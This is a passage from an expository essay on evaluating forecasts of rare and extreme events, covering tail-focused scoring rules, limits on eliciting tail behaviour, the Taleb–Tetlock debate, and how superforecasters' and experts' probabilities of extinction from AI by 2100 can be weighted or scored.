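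An evaluator can safely select cases by forecast, for example by taking every bank to which a forecaster gave more than a 5 per cent chance of failure and checking how many failed. Another option is a proper rule that concentrates on the extreme region, such as the censored likelihood score. If the outcome is above the threshold, the forecast gets its ordinary log loss. Otherwise, its loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability it gave to staying below the threshold. In the simulation, this score restores the right order, with 0.164 for the well-informed forecaster, 0.204 for the second and 2.205 for the extremist.

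Scoring rules that concentrate on the tail do not necessarily provide more evidence from the same data. Lerch and colleagues generated data from a normal distribution and tested whether different scores could distinguish it from a rival with heavier tails. When the threshold was far into the tail, ordinary log loss identified the right forecast much more often than the tail-focused scores did.

### Why scores cannot assess the tail

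Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule can reliably reveal how fast the probability of ever larger events falls, as long as expected scores are finite. This limit remains no matter how many answers are collected.

The proof mixes a small share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the true one. Suppose a loss, in millions, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ. A forecaster reports a mixture with weight 0.999 on this distribution and 0.001 on a heavier-tailed one, whose chance of exceeding x is 1/(1 + x). The forecast density is always at least 0.999 times the true density, so on any outcome the forecaster's log loss is at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, above that of a forecaster who reports the true distribution.

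The forecast puts the probability of a loss above 30 million at more than 300 million times its true value, and the forecast's mean is infinite. Yet collecting evidence of 20 to 1 against it would take at least 3,000 observations on average. If the heavy tail had a weight of one in a million, it would take at least three million. However strict the test, a forecast with a small enough weight on the heavy tail will pass it, even though its tail is completely wrong.

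A forecast with the opposite error, too thin a tail, can have an infinite expected log loss, but that loss comes from events that may never appear in the record. If the mixture were true and the forecaster reported the exponential distribution, a record of 100 observations would have a 90 per cent chance of containing nothing from the heavy-tailed part.

Asking forecasters for a single number that describes the tail does not help. The usual choice is the tail exponent α, where the chance of exceeding a large value x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α. A score can elicit a quantity only if the true value always has the lowest expected loss. When two distributions have different exponents, any mixture of them has the exponent of the one with the heavier tail, however small its share. The right answer therefore jumps as soon as that share is above zero. But the expected loss of each answer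 changes gradually with the share, so when the share is tiny, the old answer still has the lower loss. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, no finite set of elicitable quantities determines the exponent.

They point out that people seldom need the exponent itself. They may instead want the level that losses exceed in one year out of a hundred, or the average loss beyond that level. A score can elicit the level alone, or the level and the average together. Such scores may still vary too much for samples of practical size to be enough. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the theorem, finds no gain in using proper scoring rules to assess tail behaviour, and proposes a separate check of calibration in the tail. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still lists both obstacles among the limitations of its evaluation: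 scores cannot elicit the tail, and rare events need large samples.

### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme risks

These limits bear on a dispute between Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the research on superforecasters. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) referred to a "superforecasters masquerade" and wrote that using tournaments to assess tail risks "is simply wrong and violates elementary probability theory".

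Part of their argument concerns sample size. They cite an estimate that pandemic deaths have a tail exponent below 1, which makes the theoretical mean infinite, so an average of past pandemics has no finite value to converge to. Even with an exponent of 1.13, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the mean as reliably as one can with 30 observations from a normal distribution.

Yes/no questions also leave out the size of the event. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who thought the market would probably rise but bet on a fall, because a fall might be very large. If event sizes have a power-law tail with exponent α, the average size of events above a high threshold K is K × α/(α − 1). Suppose two forecasters agree that an epidemic has a 1 per cent chance of killing more than a million people. They will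 always get the same score on that yes/no question, even if one believes that α is 3, which implies an average toll of 1.5 million for such an epidemic, and the other believes that α is 1.15, which implies 7.7 million.

Questions with higher thresholds could separate the two forecasters. The first gives a 0.001 per cent chance of more than ten million deaths, and the second gives 0.07 per cent. But these probabilities are smaller than those in the bank example, so it would take thousands of independent epidemics to tell from the scores who was right.

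Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that superforecasting research never aimed to assess tails. The US intelligence community sponsored the tournaments to improve analysts' judgments on questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events that experts put between 10 and 90 per cent likely. On more than 400 questions over four years, the programme's average Brier scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of the official control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. Tetlock and colleagues argue that better forecasts of small events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, can give early warning of large ones.

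They describe the two programmes as complementary. Forecasting skill determines how many false alarms a government must accept to catch a given share of real threats. In their illustration, based on rough estimates of skill, catching half the threats means accepting a false-alarm rate of 16 per cent with superforecasters and 31 per cent with ordinary forecasters. Policymakers decide how many false alarms to tolerate. Taleb's side would tolerate many, because missing a systemic disaster is so harmful.

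Tetlock and colleagues object that this position also relies on probabilities. Taleb and colleagues accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and separating these from serious ones requires judging how likely each is. Otherwise anyone with a worst-case story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. For tail risks, Tetlock and colleagues suggest asking for whole probability distributions and using harsh scoring rules such as the logarithmic score. They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how rare events must be for the gains to disappear.

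In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues replied that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk and that tournaments are incompatible with the methods used to assess it. Evidence from Tetlock's side on long-range forecasts is mixed. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that experts on nuclear proliferation caught more real cases than non-experts at every false-alarm rate and over every forecast period. Experts had no such consistent advantage on changes to national borders.

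The bank example supports Taleb's side on what tournaments can establish. Four hundred questions about independent events with a 1 per cent chance would have favoured a forecaster who said 1 per cent over one who said 0.1 per cent by 5.6 nats on average, easily enough to tell them apart. The tournament questions were not of this kind, so success on them is at best indirect evidence of how well anyone estimates small probabilities. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, themselves call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback is slow and some questions will not resolve for decades.

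But Taleb's preferred alternative faces a similar difficulty. Extreme value theory estimates the tail exponent from the largest past events and extrapolates to larger ones. Taleb and colleagues argue that this exponent is much easier to estimate than the mean, and the method makes better use of scarce data than counting disasters does. However, Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem applies to forecasts from any source, so no proper score can confirm that the extrapolated tail is right. The extrapolation is also reliable only if future disasters resemble past ones, and Taleb and colleagues warn that increasing global travel makes past pandemics a poor guide to current risk.

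## Extinction by 2100: forecasts that cannot yet be scored

Banks fail every year, so we can eventually tell which of two forecasters better estimated their chances of failing, but we have no such record for human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected probabilities of extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The journal article *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

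### The tournament and its medians

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general. From June to October 2022 they worked on 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2030, 2050 or 2100. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, teams read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts.

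The organisers gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better. They could not pay for accuracy on questions about 2050 or 2100, so for forecasts beyond 2030 they paid participants for predicting what the others would say.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
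| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

A catastrophe is defined here as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction includes a fall in population to below 5,000. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The AI rows come from Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute. The expert medians in the AI rows cover only the 30 or so AI specialists. All the forecasts date from October 2022 or earlier, before the release of ChatGPT.

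Few participants changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants weighed weak evidence as Bayesians would, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassing feedback is remote. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

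The experts were not a random sample of their fields. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, quoting the full report, wrote that about 42 per cent of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement. Another commenter noted that 51 per cent of the experts and 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out.

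### What no score can settle

An analyst who wants one probability of extinction from AI could average 0.38 and 3 per cent. With a weight of w on the experts, the mixture forecasts 0.38 + 2.62w per cent. As with the river, the best weight depends on the real chance q:

w = (q − 0.38)/2.62, with q in per cent.

The experts should get a weight of 0.24 if q is 1 per cent and 0.62 if it is 2 per cent. Anyone who knew q could use it directly as the forecast, so they would not need the weights.

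In the earlier cases, we could use outcomes in place of this knowledge. Here, neither group's forecast can be given a log loss before 2100. We can compute each forecast's entropy, which is 0.025 nats for the superforecasters and 0.135 for the experts, but entropy measures only how confident a forecast is.

Waiting until 2100 would do little to show which forecast deserves more weight. If humanity survives, the log loss will be 0.004 nats for the superforecasters and 0.030 for the experts. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule would then raise the superforecasters' share from 0.5 to 0.507. If AI causes extinction, the experts' loss will be 2.066 nats lower than the superforecasters', but no one will be alive to calculate it.

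Forecasters also have no incentive to be honest, because nobody would be left to score their forecasts after an extinction. A forecaster who reports a probability r of extinction can only ever receive the loss for survival, −ln(1 − r), so the best report is zero whatever they believe. This is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma, since the evaluator sees only the cases without a disaster. Even an observer who survived every outcome would need about 80 to 160 independent questions of this kind, on average, to get evidence of 20 to 1 between the two groups.

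Catastrophes short of extinction leave survivors, so someone could score those forecasts in 2100. A single outcome would still be weak evidence about which group forecasts better. For catastrophe from any cause, the outcome would favour the experts by 2.2 to 1 if the catastrophe happened and the superforecasters by 1.14 to 1 if it did not.

The analyst can use only starting weights, chosen without outcomes, or weights borrowed from other questions. Equal weights give extinction from AI a probability of 1.69 per cent. Weighting by headcount (88 superforecasters and 29 experts answered this question) gives 1.03 per cent, but that estimate depends on whom the organisers managed to recruit. Switching from an arithmetic to a geometric average changes the estimate by about as much. With equal weights, the geometric average gives 1.07 per cent for extinction from AI. For catastrophe from AI, it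 gives 5.2 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the arithmetic average.

### Borrowing weights from questions that have resolved

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute compared the groups' accuracy on them, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. Four of the questions concerned AI, and the groups had given the actual outcomes these probabilities:

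| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Total log loss | 10.383 | 6.214 |

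The experts lead by 4.169 nats. Bayes' rule with equal starting weights would give them 0.985 of the weight, for an estimated 2.96 per cent probability of extinction from AI. Stacking would give them all the weight, because they did better on every question, and the estimate would be 3 per cent. However, all four outcomes reflect the same fact, that AI improved faster than either group expected. If we treat the outcomes as a single event and use the average gap of 1.042 nats, the experts' weight is 0.74 and the estimate is 2.32 per cent.

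On climate technology, by contrast, both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were less so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, whereas the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

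Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Weights based on the whole set would therefore be close to equal and return the estimate to about 1.7 per cent. An analyst can get anything from 1.7 to 3 per cent by choosing which resolved questions most resemble extinction, and log loss gives no basis for that choice.

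AI benchmarks are the natural choice, but they bear on only part of the question. For AI to cause extinction, sufficiently advanced AI must first arrive and then kill nearly everyone. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster among those who replied put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, but at 1 per cent if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. Under the same condition, the experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a good reason for them to raise their probability of the first step. No resolved question tests their judgment of the second step, on which the two groups still differ by a factor of six.

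The institute also looked for a link between individuals' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk. It sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so giving more weight to the more accurate participants would barely change the estimate. Short-run skill may still carry over to long-run forecasts, since nobody knows whose long-run forecasts are right.

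In the short-run test, participants beat a sample of the educated public by 1.82 standard deviations, but as individuals they failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The test favoured people who expect nothing unusual, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The habit of expecting nothing unusual would be disastrous in forecasting extinction. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters, which is the most encouraging result for anyone averaging forecasts.

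One question that resolves in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a probability of 1 per cent and experts 9 per cent, so a yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

### Paying people to predict each other

For distant questions, the organisers used a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). In its basic form, accurate forecasters join separate teams, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Forecasters get feedback within days, even on a question about 2100.

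Why would this lead anyone towards the truth? Karger, Monrad and colleagues model a forecaster who maximises

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f is the forecast, θ the true value, f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) the cost of effort e. The strength of the forecaster's wish to be right is α, and the strength of the prize is π. The forecaster's best report is an average of their estimate of the true value and the average forecast they expect, with weights proportional to α and π. If everyone's evidence is independent and unbiased, a forecaster's own estimate is their best guess at both, so they report it. A larger prize then also makes them work harder.

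Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs when they expect others to be wrong. Suppose someone believes that extinction from AI has a probability of 3 per cent, expects the others' forecasts to average 0.38 per cent, and cares three times as much about winning the prize as about reporting their true belief. Their best report is (3 + 3 × 0.38)/4, or about 1.04 per cent. Karger and colleagues answer that people rarely have reason to expect bias from a panel with strong track records, but in the tournament each side thought the other was wrong. The organisers reduced the problem by asking participants separately for their own forecasts and for their predictions of what experts and superforecasters would say, and basing the reciprocal score on the predictions.

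Another danger is that forecasters will settle on an answer that takes little work. Suppose three people must name the number of deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They can all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of them always does the work, and that careful work leads to the same answer, only the third outcome is stable. Both conditions are doubtful for extinction, where careful people disagree by a factor of eight.

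In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. They asked people recruited online to predict ten quantities for 30 June, such as the price of oil, new COVID-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. 1,479 people finished the survey, and the researchers excluded 195 who had rushed, failed checks or given impossible forecasts, which left 1,284. They told one group that the five people closest to the actual outcomes would win $100. A second group could win the same prizes by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that the winners would be drawn at random.

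| Group | Median error, in standard units (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 |
| Paid for matching the outcomes | −0.53 |
| Paid for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 |

The two paid groups did not differ significantly, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used the participants' whole ranges instead of their middle estimates, the group paid for matching the outcomes did better (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

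The result is good evidence that people work as hard for a reciprocal score as for one based on actual outcomes. It is weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, because the questions resolved within four weeks and the panel was the most accurate group in the study, so predicting its forecasts was close to predicting the truth.

In a second study, two teams of proven forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many US deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They were far too optimistic about the pandemic itself, however. When Karger and colleagues pooled the two teams' forecasts, the median number of deaths expected without new policies was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The country recorded almost 379,000 deaths in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months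 of 2021.

### Why the best predictors of others gave lower risks

In the tournament, participants who scored best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group on AI:

| Group | Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
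| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

Using only these 21 people's forecasts and weighting the two groups equally gives a 0.16 per cent chance of extinction from AI, about a tenth of the 1.69 per cent from the full groups.

Superforecasters scored higher overall than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may simply know one another's views, because they belong to a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts. Five experts are also too few to carry much weight.

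The scoring could by itself favour low numbers. If the penalty is the squared error in percentage points, as in the 2021 experiment, someone who guesses that the superforecasters' median is 0.05 per cent when it is 0.38 has a penalty of 0.11, while someone who guesses 3 per cent has one of 6.9. People tend to imagine that others think as they do, so worried participants will guess high and receive large penalties, while unworried ones can be wrong by a similar factor and receive very small ones. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated the long-range forecasts of others, but this does not show that they were wrong about AI.

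Reciprocal scores can stand in for log loss on extinction only if the panel's median is close to the truth and people who predict the panel's answers well also judge the distant future well. The method cannot detect errors that the whole panel shares, and the question format may have caused one. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a million, than when they answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on participants who were used to probabilities. But if the format pushed up everyone's answers in the tournament, the participants would have predicted each other's answers just as well.

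In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that reciprocal scores are only a "silver standard". They would trust these scores only where they have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict objective outcomes. They suggest pairing every slow-resolving question with a reciprocal one, so that researchers can check the link between the two as the questions are settled. Researchers can do this for questions about 2030 and 2050, but they will have to extrapolate the link to extinction itself.

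### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec proposed a way to score opinions against other opinions in 2004, and called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will pick each answer. A respondent who picks answer k scores

ln(xₖ/gₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ/xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the share who actually picked answer j, yⱼ is the share this respondent predicted, and gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k.

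The second term is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(x, y), which is the extra expected log loss from using the respondent's predictions to forecast a randomly chosen participant's answer. The first term rewards picking an answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people say whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1 per cent. Forty say yes, and each predicts that half of the group will say yes. Sixty say no, and each predicts that a quarter of the group will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for yes is 0.330, below the actual share of 0.4.

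| Answer | First term | Second term | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.193 | −0.020 | 0.173 |
| No | −0.061 | −0.054 | −0.115 |

The minority wins, because its answer was surprisingly common. Weighted by the number of people, the scores sum to zero.

The rule encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who believes that the chance is above 1 per cent should expect this view to be more common than people who disagree will predict, so their honest answer has the best expected first term. The argument assumes a large number of respondents who start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, update them by Bayes' rule, and expect everyone else to answer honestly. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Frank and colleagues in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

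But honesty was probably not what divided the tournament's two sides. A sincere opinion can be wrong, and the serum helps with that only under a stronger condition. With unlimited respondents who meet the assumptions, Prelec's scores rank people by the probability they gave to the true state of the world. This exact ranking does not hold with any finite number of respondents. The "state" here is whatever determines how common each opinion is. If 40 per cent of people would say yes whether or not AI is going to cause extinction, their answers contain no information about extinction. The score can therefore stand in for log loss only if the distribution of opinions already reflects whether AI is going to cause extinction.

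### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike by counting past impacts and using physics. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted model, so on their view its probabilities are opinions written as precise numbers. They add that a repeat of the tournament might produce different results. The wide range of published estimates supports their argument. Hadshar lists estimates of existential catastrophe or extinction from AI ranging from 0.0005 per cent to 10 per cent by 2120, though the definitions differ.

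A Metaculus product manager who had previously worked at the institute replied that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, only vaguer ones, and that numerical forecasts should change as evidence arrives. The reply's example is the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while newspapers contradicted one another. Russia invaded on 24 February, so the log loss of the forecast fell from 1.079 in mid-December to 0.357 on 11 February. These losses can be calculated only because the question resolved, and forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot yet be scored this way.

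The reply's better argument concerns what would change people's minds. In its example, one person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. After a cyberattack that uses AI to shut down the US power grid for a day, the first moves to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2 per cent, because the second expected such an attack and the first gave it a 1 per cent chance. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, since 1 per cent of one in a thousand is already ten times their original estimate. The most they could consistently move to is one in ten thousand. This is a reason to state forecasts as numbers, since nobody could have detected the inconsistency if the first person had only said "almost certainly not".

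The reply also suggests distrusting people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress. That would mean giving the superforecasters less weight, but, as the 2025 results show, this tests their views on how fast AI will advance, not on whether it will be lethal. In a later project by the institute, 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk looked for near-term questions that would settle the dispute. The reply concedes that much of the disagreement stemmed from fundamental differences in worldview.

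Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, and giving AI the largest share of a small increase in funding may be one. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave AI the largest share every time, except that the superforecasters put nuclear risk first for the $50 billion in the final survey. A funder with a little more to spend therefore does not need to weight the two groups' forecasts, but a government does if it is considering a rule that is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction from AI exceeds 2 per cent. The rule passes only if the experts get a weight above 0.62, and the borrowed weights include values above and below that.
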